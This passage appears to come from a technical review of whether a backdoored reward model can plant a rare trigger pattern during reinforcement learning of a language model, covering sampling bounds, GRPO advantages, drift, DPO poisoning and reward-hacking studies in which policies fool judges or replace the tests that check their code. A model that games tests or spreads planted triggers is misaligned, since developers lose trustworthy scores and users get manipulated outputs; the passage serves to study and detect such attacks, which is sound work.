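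A pattern's absence from a small test is only weak evidence that it will never be sampled in training. If a pattern doesn't appear in 100 independent samples, its probability could still be as high as 3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Wu, Xuan and colleagues calculate that even after 8,192 samples without a success, the probability could be about 0.037 percent. At that rate, a best-of-N round of 1.25 million rollouts would contain more than 450 successes. To show that a pattern is rarer than one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 samples without it. For a fixed string, a developer can more easily compute the probability of its tokens in typical contexts, which can reveal values far too small to measure by sampling.

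How much each of the three meanings matters depends on the pattern. If all 50,000 tokens are equally likely, a random string of ten tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ at any given position, so no run will sample it by chance. A common closing phrase such as "I hope this helps" might appear in one response in a thousand. It could be missing from a test of 100 responses and still appear about a hundred times in a run of 100,000. A style, such as a warm tone, is present to some degree in almost every response, so there is nearly always something to reward.

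### The optimum and what training reaches

The best policy under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). The exponential can outweigh a tiny starting probability, which seems to contradict the argument.

Suppose the reference policy writes a pattern with probability p = 10⁻⁹. Responses with the pattern earn a 3-point bonus, and rewards are otherwise equal. With β = 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds of the pattern by e³⁰, or about 10¹³. This raises the odds from one in a billion to about 10,700 to 1, so the optimal policy writes the pattern in 99.99 percent of its responses. But a run of 100,000 rollouts has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sampling the pattern even once.

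With β at 0.2, the multiplier is e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, and the optimal share is only 0.33 percent. The chance of a hit under the reference policy doesn't change. The table also includes a more common pattern and one with a probability of zero. The values in the last column hold if the probability stays at its starting value until the first hit.

| Starting probability | β | Share of responses with the pattern at the optimum | Chance of a hit in 100,000 rollouts |
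|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 | 99.7% | Over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0.2% | Over 99.99% |
| 0 | Any | 0% | 0% |

The optimum shifts so abruptly because of the KL penalty. For writing a one-in-a-billion pattern almost every time, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of a billion, or about 20.7β. That is 2.1 points at β = 0.1, which is less than the bonus, and 4.1 points at β = 0.2, which is more. The penalty equals the bonus at a β of about 0.145. If the pattern's starting probability is zero, the penalty for writing it at all is infinite, so no finite bonus can outweigh it.

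Wu, Xuan and colleagues derive the same formula for rewards of 0 or 1, although their β is the inverse of the one used here. They also show that the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of every rewarded response by the same factor. So if the reference policy produces one rewarded version of a phrase ten times as often as another, the optimal policy does too.

The optimum therefore shows which policy would be best, but not whether training will reach it. For a rare pattern, the formula can predict almost complete success for the attacker even when training almost always gives the same result as clean training.

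### What a single hit does

Suppose the policy does produce the pattern once. Under GRPO, take a group of G rollouts in which the others all score R and the one with the pattern scores R + b. The mean is R + b/G, so the hit exceeds it by b(G − 1)/G. The standard deviation is b√(G − 1)/G. Dividing the first by the second gives

advantage of the hit = √(G − 1),

and the bonus b has disappeared. In a group of 16, the advantage is 3.87 whether the bonus is 3 points or 3 million. Each of the other 15 rollouts gets −0.26.

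The size of the bonus matters more when the other rewards vary. If the other 15 rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the hit exceeds their average by 3 points, its advantage is about 2.3. Making that gap ten times larger raises the advantage only to 3.8, just below the limit. An attacker can plant a reward large enough to stand out from ordinary differences in quality, but under this normalization a larger reward does not make up for a pattern being rarely sampled.

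Other algorithms do not have this limit. In PPO without normalization, a bonus of 300 initially pushes about 100 times as hard as a bonus of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the hit's advantage is b(G − 1)/G. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) notes that RLOO, which also compares rollouts for the same prompt, doesn't divide by the standard deviation either. Some PPO implementations rescale advantages across the whole batch, which brings back a similar limit.

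Without normalization, a larger bonus strengthens the effect of a hit but doesn't make the first hit more likely. Clipping limits this effect by restricting each PPO update, and *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) compares it to a soft boundary around the old policy. The reward model is also unlikely to learn an enormous bonus, because once the chosen response in a pair leads by 10 points, the pair's gradient is scaled by only about 0.00005.

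Sampling the pattern once may also not be enough to establish it. If an update raises the probability of each token in a ten-token phrase by 20 percent, the phrase becomes 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as likely. If the phrase started at one in a billion, the policy would still need about 160 million rollouts on average to sample it again, and other updates could undo the gain before then. The real increase could be larger, because clipping does not strictly limit it. But a pattern that starts at one in 10,000 is much more likely to be reinforced, because the policy samples it about ten times in 100,000 rollouts even if its probability never rises.

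### Credit for fragments

The second premise, that an unsampled response gets no score, is true of the complete response. But the reward model is a neural network and may give part of the bonus to text that resembles the planted pattern. If the policy samples such text, the poisoning can affect training even if the policy never samples the full pattern.

In theory, rewarding partial progress can greatly reduce the number of reward checks needed to learn a sequence. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, compare a reward for a fully correct sequence with one that also checks each partial sequence. With k possible tokens and a sequence of length N, the worst-case number of checks grows in proportion to kᴺ with the full-sequence reward and to Nk with the partial-sequence reward. For a random ten-token string and a vocabulary of 50,000, kᴺ is about 10⁴⁷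 and Nk is 500,000. The actual number of checks also depends on other factors, but a reward that guided the policy one token at a time could make it feasible to learn a string that would otherwise be infeasible.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also tested this on a small artificial task with sequences of 128 tokens and 32 possible tokens at each position. For four of the 32 kinds of prompt, the starting model gave the correct answer a probability below 10⁻¹². They trained it for 4,000 steps with 1,024 samples per step. The probabilities of those four answers stayed near zero when they rewarded only complete answers, but the average rose when they rewarded correct partial answers.

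The reward in that experiment checked every partial sequence perfectly, which a poisoned reward model is unlikely to do. The poisoned comparisons contain the whole string or none of it, so they don't train the reward model to score three correct tokens above two. It may recognize the string by one distinctive token and ignore the rest. The evidence for partial credit is better when the pattern is meaningful. For example, Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward models also favored mentions of companies and groups similar to the ones they had learned to reward.

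GRPO could make even very small partial credit effective. If one rollout earns 0.03 points for a fragment and the scores in its group are otherwise equal, its advantage is √(G − 1), the same as for the full bonus. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of the bonus cancels out, whether it is large or small, unless differences in quality between the rollouts hide it.

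Partial credit can also keep the policy from learning the full pattern. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. In one version, the model earned half a point for each instruction it followed, and in the other, it earned a reward only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could learn only that one with half-point rewards, but it learned both with all-or-nothing rewards. When the instructions were about equally easy, both versions usually worked. In other cases, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial rewards, and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

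They explain the failures with a theorem about a policy that chooses between a rare best response and a more common mediocre one. Training first shifts probability to the mediocre response because the policy samples it more often. Once that response has nearly all the probability, the gradient almost vanishes and the policy can remain stuck for an arbitrarily long time. An attacker who wants a full advertising slogan could face the same problem. If half the slogan earns most of the bonus and the policy already writes that half fairly often, the policy may learn only that half, though this might be enough for an attacker who only wants a brand name mentioned.

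### Similar responses and drift

A response can become more likely even if the policy never samples it, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses. Shang and colleagues give an exact formula for this in their simplified policy, where each response y has a list of numbers φ(y) that describes its features. A response's logit is the quantity that the policy turns into a probability, and a higher logit relative to those of other responses means a higher probability. Its rate of change is

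π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where A is the advantage, the sum covers all other responses z, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how similar z is to y. The first term is the response's effect on itself, and the sum is the effect of all the others.

Other responses affect a rare pattern's logit far more than the pattern's own advantage does. Suppose y has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and an advantage of 3, with ‖φ(y)‖² equal to 1. A similar response has a probability of 0.2, an advantage of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9. The first term, which comes from y itself, is 3 × 10⁻⁹, while the similar response contributes 0.09, or 30 million times as much. If the similar response had an advantage of −0.5 instead, it would lower the rare pattern's logit by the same amount.

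The no-sample argument shows only that a pattern's bonus has no effect until the pattern is sampled. The pattern may still become common for other reasons. In the pair of runs with the same random seed, its probability would rise equally with and without the bonus until the policy had drifted far enough to produce a hit. The chance of a hit depends on the sum of the pattern's probabilities over all rollouts in the run, not on its base rate. If a pattern starts at 10⁻⁹ and drifts up to 10⁻⁵ for the second half of a run of 100,000 rollouts, the expected number of hits is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is about 39 percent.

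Such drift could make a closing phrase more common. If the reward model generally prefers friendly answers, clean training may teach the policy to end more often with an offer of help, which makes a particular wording of that offer more likely. The policy can also drift toward an extremely effusive style that is too rare to appear in the first batch, becoming gradually warmer if the reward model gives a higher score at each step. By contrast, good answers do not generally resemble a random string, so nothing in clean training should make that string more likely.

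Drift can also work against the attacker. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which the starting policy gives the best response at least about one time in six. They train it with REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, using exact gradients. The average reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best response at first falls to an exponentially small value because other fairly good responses gain probability faster. Training can then take exponentially long to recover. A pattern that was easy to sample at the start could disappear from the rollouts in the same way, even if it earned the highest reward.

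The KL penalty doesn't prevent this in their example. A penalty weak enough to let the policy approach the highest reward is too weak to keep the best response common. Huang and colleagues propose repeatedly replacing the reference policy with the latest policy, which permits a stronger penalty at each stage. In their theoretical setting, this keeps good responses likely enough to be sampled. But such resets would also weaken the KL penalty's protection against a backdoor. With β at 0.2, each of two stages multiplies the odds of a rewarded pattern by e¹⁵, so together they have the same optimum as one stage with β at 0.1.

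### Wider sampling

Developers can also make rare tokens more likely by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the token probabilities more even. Suppose each of a phrase's five tokens has a probability of 0.1, and the only alternative at each step has a probability of 0.9. At a temperature of 1, the whole phrase has a probability of one in 100,000, so it is expected to appear once in 100,000 rollouts. At 1.5, each of its tokens has a probability of about 0.19, and the expected number of appearances rises to about 23.

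A higher temperature would therefore make an uncommon closing phrase much easier to find. It wouldn't help with a random string. Even uniform sampling, which would produce only gibberish, gives a particular ten-token string a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ at each position. A 200-token response has 191 positions where the string could start, which raises the chance only to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

Some training methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied choices. The bonus spreads the extra probability over many tokens rather than directing it to the attacker's phrase. More varied tokens also don't guarantee more varied responses. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that some reasoning models became less predictable from one token to the next after reinforcement learning, while their final answers became more alike.

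Their results also show why failing to find a response in even a large sample isn't conclusive. A small reasoning model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model had failed in all of at least 1,024 attempts. It also failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Those tests measured correct answers rather than planted patterns, but they show that training can make some responses common enough for sampling to detect and others too rare.

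### Harmful compliance under a trigger

The argument applies equally to a prompt-side trigger, since a policy that refuses every triggered request gives the reward model no compliant response to score. Only rollouts with the trigger can produce such a response. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 rollouts are responses to triggered requests, and the policy complies with one such request in 10,000. The expected number of compliant responses is 0.1, so the chance of sampling at least one is about 10 percent. If the reward model prefers compliance by 2 points and β is 0.1, the optimal policy complies with triggered requests more than 99.99 percent of the time. As with the one-in-a-billion phrase, calculating the optimal policy does not reveal that training will probably fail to reach it.

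The three meanings of "never" also matter when judging a starting policy. If the policy refuses all 100 triggered requests in a test, its true compliance rate could still be 3 percent, which would produce about 30 compliant responses among the 1,000 triggered rollouts. Truncated sampling could reduce that to zero if compliance always begins with a token that the sampler excludes.

Unlike a fixed phrase, compliance can take a huge number of forms, some of them partial. A poisoned reward model might score a hesitant refusal higher than a firm one, or a refusal that includes some useful detail higher than one that doesn't. Those differences could lead the policy towards compliance before it has ever complied fully. But the policy could also stop at vague, partly helpful refusals if these already earn most of the available reward.

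Drift is more likely to weaken this attack than an attack that rewards a style, because the refusals that the policy learns on clean harmful requests can spread to triggered ones. A warm tone doesn't have this problem if the reward model favors it on every prompt.

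## What experiments show about which rewarded patterns are found

If a policy learns only from responses it samples, its initial behavior should help predict which rewarded patterns it learns. The closest tests of this prediction come from research on reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The flaw is usually accidental, but the policy finds it the same way it would find a response-side trigger, by sampling a response that the scorer happens to reward.

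### Fourteen ways to fool a judge

When a program can't check an answer, developers sometimes ask a language model to judge whether it matches a reference answer. Some of these judges wrongly accept a lone "{" as the solution to a maths problem, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They studied 14 families of patterns, including gibberish, bare claims that the answer is correct, and text posing as a system message.

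Before training, they estimated each pattern's base rate from 4,000 samples of the starting policy. They also measured the judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of 471 maths problems on which it accepted the pattern as a correct answer. Multiplying the two by the number of rollouts in a training step gives the pattern's exposure:

exposure = rollouts per step × base rate × false-positive rate.

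Exposure is the expected number of rewarded examples the policy produces per step at the start of training. Each GRPO step had 32 prompts with 8 rollouts each, 256 in total. If a pattern has a base rate of 2 percent and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, its exposure is about 3.1.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model that almost never produced the patterns on its own. Of its 174,760 responses to candidate problems, 19 belonged to any of the 14 families. At that rate, a judge that accepted every such response would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. Lyu and colleagues trained this policy for 300 steps against a judge that a policy had exploited in earlier research. The policy produced 5 such responses in 76,800 rollouts and never began to exploit the judge.

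Another judge built for the study accepted every answer that lacked the standard box around the final result. The policy began to exploit this judge at step 150, after about 300 accepted responses, which were about 0.8 percent of the rollouts up to that point. This judge is the closest in the study to a reward model with an unconditional response-side trigger, because it rewarded one property of the response on every problem.

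### Seeding the patterns

To see how the patterns compete, Lyu and colleagues first had to make them more common, a step they call seeding. They replaced some of 2,000 correct answers from the policy with the patterns, then fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. In the main experiment, each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples (6, 24 or 80 copies). Together, the 14 patterns replaced about a quarter of the examples. The researchers prepared three starting policies and rotated the percentages among the patterns, so a pattern that was common in one policy was rare in another.

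Seeding resembles the poisoned fine-tuning in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, but here the researchers varied the amount of seeding and kept the judge the same, so they could separate the effect of the base rate from that of the reward.

A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test responses in which it fooled the judge was at least 5 percentage points higher than at the start, in two consecutive tests. The winner is the first pattern to reach that point. The last three columns of the table give the number of runs in which each measure correctly predicted the winner.

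| Type of run | Runs | Runs with exploitation | Exposure | Base rate alone | False-positive rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 patterns seeded, hard problems | 21 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 14 patterns seeded, easy problems | 12 | 0 | – | – | – |
| No patterns seeded, hard problems | 3 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 14 patterns seeded, one blocked by a rule | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Only two patterns seeded, hard problems | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

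The base rate alone was a poor predictor because a common pattern earns no reward if the judge rejects it. In 5 of the 12 main runs with exploitation, the winning pattern had the highest product of base rate and false-positive rate without having the highest value of either. The runs with only two seeded patterns are the most convincing, because the researchers chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. The researchers recorded their predictions before training. Seeded examples made up only 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning data in those runs.

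In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rose sharply in frequency. An exposure of 1.92 corresponds to about 0.75 percent of rollouts earning a reward for the pattern, well below the 5.3 percent base rate that Baumgärtner and colleagues thought their attack might need. Of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, eight had no pattern above 1.92, and none of those eight showed exploitation, while 12 of the other 13 runs did.

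The threshold probably depends on how long training lasts. The winning patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. According to the fitted relationship, exploitation should begin after about 80 steps for a pattern with an exposure of 3.3, and after about 165 for one with half that exposure. Extending the fit to an exposure of 0.028, the most the unseeded policy could have had, gives about 11,000 steps. This extrapolation is very uncertain, partly because the seeded patterns tended to fade from the policy's output unless the judge rewarded them.

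Exposure predicted which pattern became dominant first, but not always which one was dominant at the end. In three of the two-pattern runs, the other seeded pattern had replaced the first by step 300, despite a starting exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46. The judge accepted this second pattern more often, and once the first pattern filled most of each group, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could still get a positive advantage. In another run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the policy's responses, so the first pattern stayed dominant. A rarer pattern can therefore still take over if the judge accepts it more often and the policy keeps sampling it.

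All these results come from one small policy, and the 12 main runs with exploitation share only three starting points. There is good evidence that both factors matter in this setting, but the exact threshold shouldn't be expected to hold elsewhere.

### Why the easy problems protected the policy

On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not take off. GRPO's advantage explains most of this. If the judge gives rewards of 0 or 1 and accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

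√( 7(1 − q) / 8q ).

Early in training, the judges that were easy to fool accepted 19 to 23 percent of responses to hard problems, which gave each accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61 to 67 percent of responses to easy problems, where the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on a hard problem. Rejected uses of the pattern have a negative advantage, so the pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. For example, if the judge accepts a pattern half the time but accepts ordinary answers two thirds of the time, training will discourage the pattern.

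Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that replaces the false-positive rate with the pattern's expected advantage. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it gave lower values to patterns on easy problems.

A backdoored reward model might not offer the same protection. A judge can reward an exploit at most as much as a correct answer, but a reward model with a large planted bonus can score the pattern above any good answer. The pattern could then have a positive advantage even on prompts that the policy already answers well.

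### When a coding loophole takes over

A developer can know which pattern will dominate without knowing when it will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this timing using programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, in 325 runs with 33 combinations of settings. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited a loophole.

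The main loophole lets the model replace the tests that check its program. The prompt mentions a function called run_tests() that will evaluate the program but doesn't show the function. If the model writes its own run_tests(), the environment runs that version and gives full reward when it passes. In a second environment, the prompt shows a few example tests, and a program that only hard-codes their answers can earn full reward.

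Before training, the researchers sampled 1,024 programs per problem for the first loophole and 256 for the second. They labeled each program as correct, hacking or other, which gave three starting probabilities for every problem. Their simulator, SimHack, draws imaginary rollouts from these probabilities, computes advantages much as GRPO does, and adjusts the probabilities for the next step. It learns the size of the adjustments from a few real training runs. An exploit on one problem can make exploits on other problems more likely. The researchers repeated the simulation 100 times to get a range of possible onset times.

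SimHack, a simulator fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted onset for the larger model under eight training recipes. Its predicted median onset differed from the real median by 11.3 percent on average. Predicting the median of five real runs from the median of five others with the same recipe gave an error of 23.5 percent, because onset varied a lot between identical runs. SimHack also ranked the recipes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real onset.

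One of the eight recipes has an error of zero for both methods, probably because exploitation never reached half of the rollouts. In that case, the researchers record the last training step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is still much lower, at 12.9 percent compared with 26.9 percent for the other method.

The starting rate of hacking did not determine the onset. In one comparison, the policy that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark. The training recipe also had a large effect, with onset coming earlier when there were more rollouts per problem or when the easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that exploits had fewer correct programs to compete with when the hard problems were concentrated at the end. This fits the difference Lyu and colleagues found between easy and hard problems. Deng and colleagues also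 used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training, these delayed onset by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four standard orders.

The second environment shows that the flawed response that is most common at first does not always become dominant. Among programs that passed only the visible examples, ordinary wrong solutions were initially much more common than clear hard-coding, but hard-coding came to dominate. Deng and colleagues attribute this to hard-coding spreading from problems where it was rewarded to other problems.

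These findings are compatible with the success of exposure as a predictor because the two studies make different comparisons. Lyu and colleagues predicted which of several patterns would win in a single run, where all the patterns share the same policy, problems and learning rate. Deng and colleagues predicted when one kind of exploit would take over across runs in which those conditions differ. A pattern's base rate can be informative for the first prediction but insufficient for the second.

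Using SimHack also requires knowing which exploits to predict. The researchers had a program that recognized the exploits and had already watched them spread in earlier runs. A developer who suspects an unknown backdoor has no such program and has not seen the exploit spread.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the starting model?

Researchers have studied a similar question about desirable behavior more extensively. Reinforcement learning makes models better at maths and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them to solve problems they could not solve before or only makes rare successes more common. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

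Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers also followed one GRPO run on 2,000 maths problems, and the table gives the results on those same problems.

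| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Each step used 1,024 rollouts, so the policy made about 230 attempts at each problem over 450 steps. A test with 256 attempts therefore roughly shows which problems the starting policy could have solved at least once in training. The policy received no reward to learn from on problems it failed every time. It could still have learned to solve them by training on similar problems, but apparently this happened too rarely to make up for the successes it lost.

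The starting model solved 23 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved all but one of these. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training methods keep a model within the range of what its starting version can solve.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that sufficiently long training does expand this range. They train with GRPO and use several measures to keep the policy exploring, including periodic resets of the reference policy. Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested one of the resulting models on puzzles, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. Across all their benchmarks, the model lost access to more problems than it gained, but results varied widely by task. The table shows four tasks.

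| Task | Start, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest number of attempts | Start, largest number | ProRL, largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Coloring a graph with 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Counting legs | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

The starting model rarely colored a 20-vertex graph correctly. It appeared unable to do so with one or two attempts, but with 4,096 attempts it solved 90 percent of the problems at least once. After training, the model solved 88 percent on its first attempt. It might have learned this partly from smaller graphs, since the starting model already solved 10 to 14 percent of the other graph-coloring problems in one attempt.

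Both sides can cite these results, because training made the model far more capable in ordinary use, but most of what it could do afterward was already possible for the starting model. The first fact matters more to someone worried about a backdoor, since an attack that raises a pattern from one response in thousands to nine in ten has succeeded, even if the starting policy could already produce that pattern.

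The dispute has continued in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of tasks can take a model beyond its starting range.

### Why pass@k can't show that a probability is zero

Failing in all k attempts doesn't show that success is impossible, just as a pattern's absence from a small test doesn't show it will never appear. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct answer, though only after an astronomical number of attempts. Their conclusion is about numbers of attempts that are practical for developers.

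Sampling settings can also produce a count of zero for a response that the model can give. Yue and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p sampling at 0.95, both of which suppress rare tokens. Their GRPO runs used a temperature of 1.0, so a response that never appears in such a test might still appear during training.

A model may also reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with thousands of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. Of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, 24 had at least one valid solution. Luck therefore explains little of that result, but Wu and colleagues warn that even rare mistakes by the checker can affect results when the number of attempts (k) is very large.

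Yue and colleagues used a test that doesn't depend on sampling a correct solution. They measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the starting model, which is how unpredictable the text is given that model's probabilities. The solutions were about as predictable as the starting model's own more typical ones. This test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can be low even when the complete response is very improbable. For example, a 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. The result shows that the trained model reasons in a way familiar from the starting model, but the starting model would almost never write the same solution word for word.

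This difference matters when applying the results to triggers. A correct solution, like harmful compliance, can take many forms, and their probabilities add up. A fixed string has only one form, so it can be far less likely than a correct answer to a problem that is very hard for the model.

### From natural loopholes to planted triggers

The loopholes in these studies are easier to find than an arbitrary string would be. When a prompt mentions run_tests() without showing it, a model may well write the function itself. Hard-coding the visible examples solves part of the task, and a model may do it when it can't solve the rest. Nothing in an ordinary prompt makes a model likely to produce a random ten-token trigger.

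In other ways, a planted trigger could spread more easily than an accidental flaw. The patterns Lyu and colleagues studied replace the answer, so a policy that uses them stops solving the problem. A trigger such as a favorable mention of a company can sit inside a good answer, which earns the bonus in addition to its ordinary reward. An attacker can also choose a pattern that policies already produce fairly often, while a judge's accidental flaws may reward patterns a policy never writes.

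Reward models also differ from judges in that they give graded scores, and a response with the trigger can still lose to a better response without it. A false-positive rate describes a judge's flaw well because a judge only accepts or rejects a response. For a reward model, the natural counterpart of exposure would be the base rate multiplied by the average advantage of responses that contain the trigger. This is close to the second score that Lyu and colleagues tested, but nobody appears to have tried it on a poisoned reward model.

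The studies support the basic prediction. When Lyu and colleagues kept the judge the same and changed only how often the policy produced each pattern, a different pattern won. Exploitation began only after hundreds of rewarded examples, so a few chance hits would probably not be enough to start it.

### What sampling before training can rule out

A developer who suspects a particular pattern can sample the starting policy and count how often it appears. Setting the chance of n samples without the pattern, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest base rate that remains plausible at the 95 percent confidence level:

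p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The table applies the bound to a training run of 76,800 rollouts, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

| Samples without the pattern | Highest plausible base rate | Expected examples in training at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,300 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 225 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 58 |
| 76,800 | 0.0039% | 3 |
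| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.2 |

Even if a developer tests as many samples as there are training rollouts and finds no examples, the training run could still contain about three. To keep the chance of even one example below 5 percent, the developer would need about 60 times as many clean samples as training rollouts, or 4.6 million here.

Ruling out a takeover takes much less compute. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 samples, its exposure in Lyu and colleagues' setup is at most 0.19, a tenth of the lowest exposure at which they saw exploitation in the main runs. So 4,000 samples, about 5 percent of the rollouts in a training run, were enough to identify every pattern that could realistically take over within 300 steps. A run ten times as long would need a lower exposure limit, and a run with a higher learning rate might too.

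A zero count also causes a problem in simulations, because SimHack uses the logarithms of probabilities and zero has no logarithm. Deng and colleagues therefore replace zeros with a small positive value. The predicted onset of an exploit that never appears in the initial samples could depend partly on which value they chose.

The bound applies only to the conditions tested, so the developer has to sample with the same temperature, truncation and mix of prompts as in training. If 1 percent of the prompts contain a trigger phrase, only 40 of 4,000 samples respond to triggered prompts, and the pattern could still appear in up to about 7 percent of such responses. If no test prompts include the phrase, the test doesn't measure what the policy does when it is present.

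Counting also requires knowing which pattern to look for. A developer who has no pattern in mind could score the samples with the reward model and read those with unexpectedly high rewards. Any pattern common enough to spread during training in Lyu and colleagues' main runs would appear about 30 times or more in 4,000 samples, and a large bonus should push many of those examples towards the top of the reward ranking. This check would miss a pattern that is rare at the start and becomes more common during training for reasons unrelated to the bonus.

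The result can also go out of date before reinforcement learning begins, because fine-tuning can change how often the policy produces a pattern. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, including 20 copies of a claim that the answer was correct among 2,000 fine-tuning examples raised that pattern's base rate to between 0.4 and 0.6 percent. The original policy had produced all 14 patterns combined in about 0.01 percent of its responses.

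## How an unsampled pattern can enter the policy's outputs

A reward model can't reinforce a pattern that the policy never writes, but other parts of training can make the policy start writing it. Once the pattern appears occasionally, a backdoored reward model can reinforce it.

The simplest way is for the policy to imitate fine-tuning examples that contain the pattern. This explains the pattern's starting rates in the attacks of Baumgärtner and colleagues, who put poisoned replies into the supervised fine-tuning data, and in Lyu and colleagues' seeded policies. An attacker who controls only the comparisons can also introduce the pattern if the developer fine-tunes the policy on the chosen responses from the same dataset. Developers do reuse data this way; Fu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned on chosen responses before preference training, though they kept the poisoned ones out.

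### Training directly on stored responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the two stored responses in each comparison, without any rollouts. Let u(y) = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), which is zero when training begins and rises if the policy makes y more likely than the reference policy does. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ( β · [ u(chosen) − u(rejected) ] ),

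and each step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

β · σ( β · [ u(rejected) − u(chosen) ] ) · [ ∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x) ].

In the policy-gradient formula, each response's influence is proportional to its probability, so an improbable response has almost none. The expression above does not include this probability as a factor. At the start of training, both values of u are zero and the sigmoid is one half, so every comparison gets a weight of β/2, whether the policy would write the chosen response once in a hundred draws or once in 10¹⁰⁰.

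But the loss depends on the ratio of two probabilities, so it can fall without the chosen response becoming more likely. With β at 0.1, raising the implied preference for the chosen response from 50 to 90 percent requires its probability relative to the rejected response to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The policy could do this by making the chosen response 3.5 billion times as likely, or by making the chosen response ten times less likely and the rejected one 35 billion times less likely.

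The DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* shows that a model can learn to prefer the attacker's response but still rarely produce it. The attack was meant to make the model express a negative view of AI when a certain topic appeared in the prompt. Before training, a Pythia model gave the attacker's response the higher probability in 6.5 percent of pairs, and a Qwen model did so in 1.3 percent. After one pass over the poisoned data, the figures were 98.7 and 99.6 percent. On new prompts, however, the Pythia model produced the behavior 30 percent of the time, and the Qwen model did so only 7 percent of the time, even though it had learned the preference more completely.

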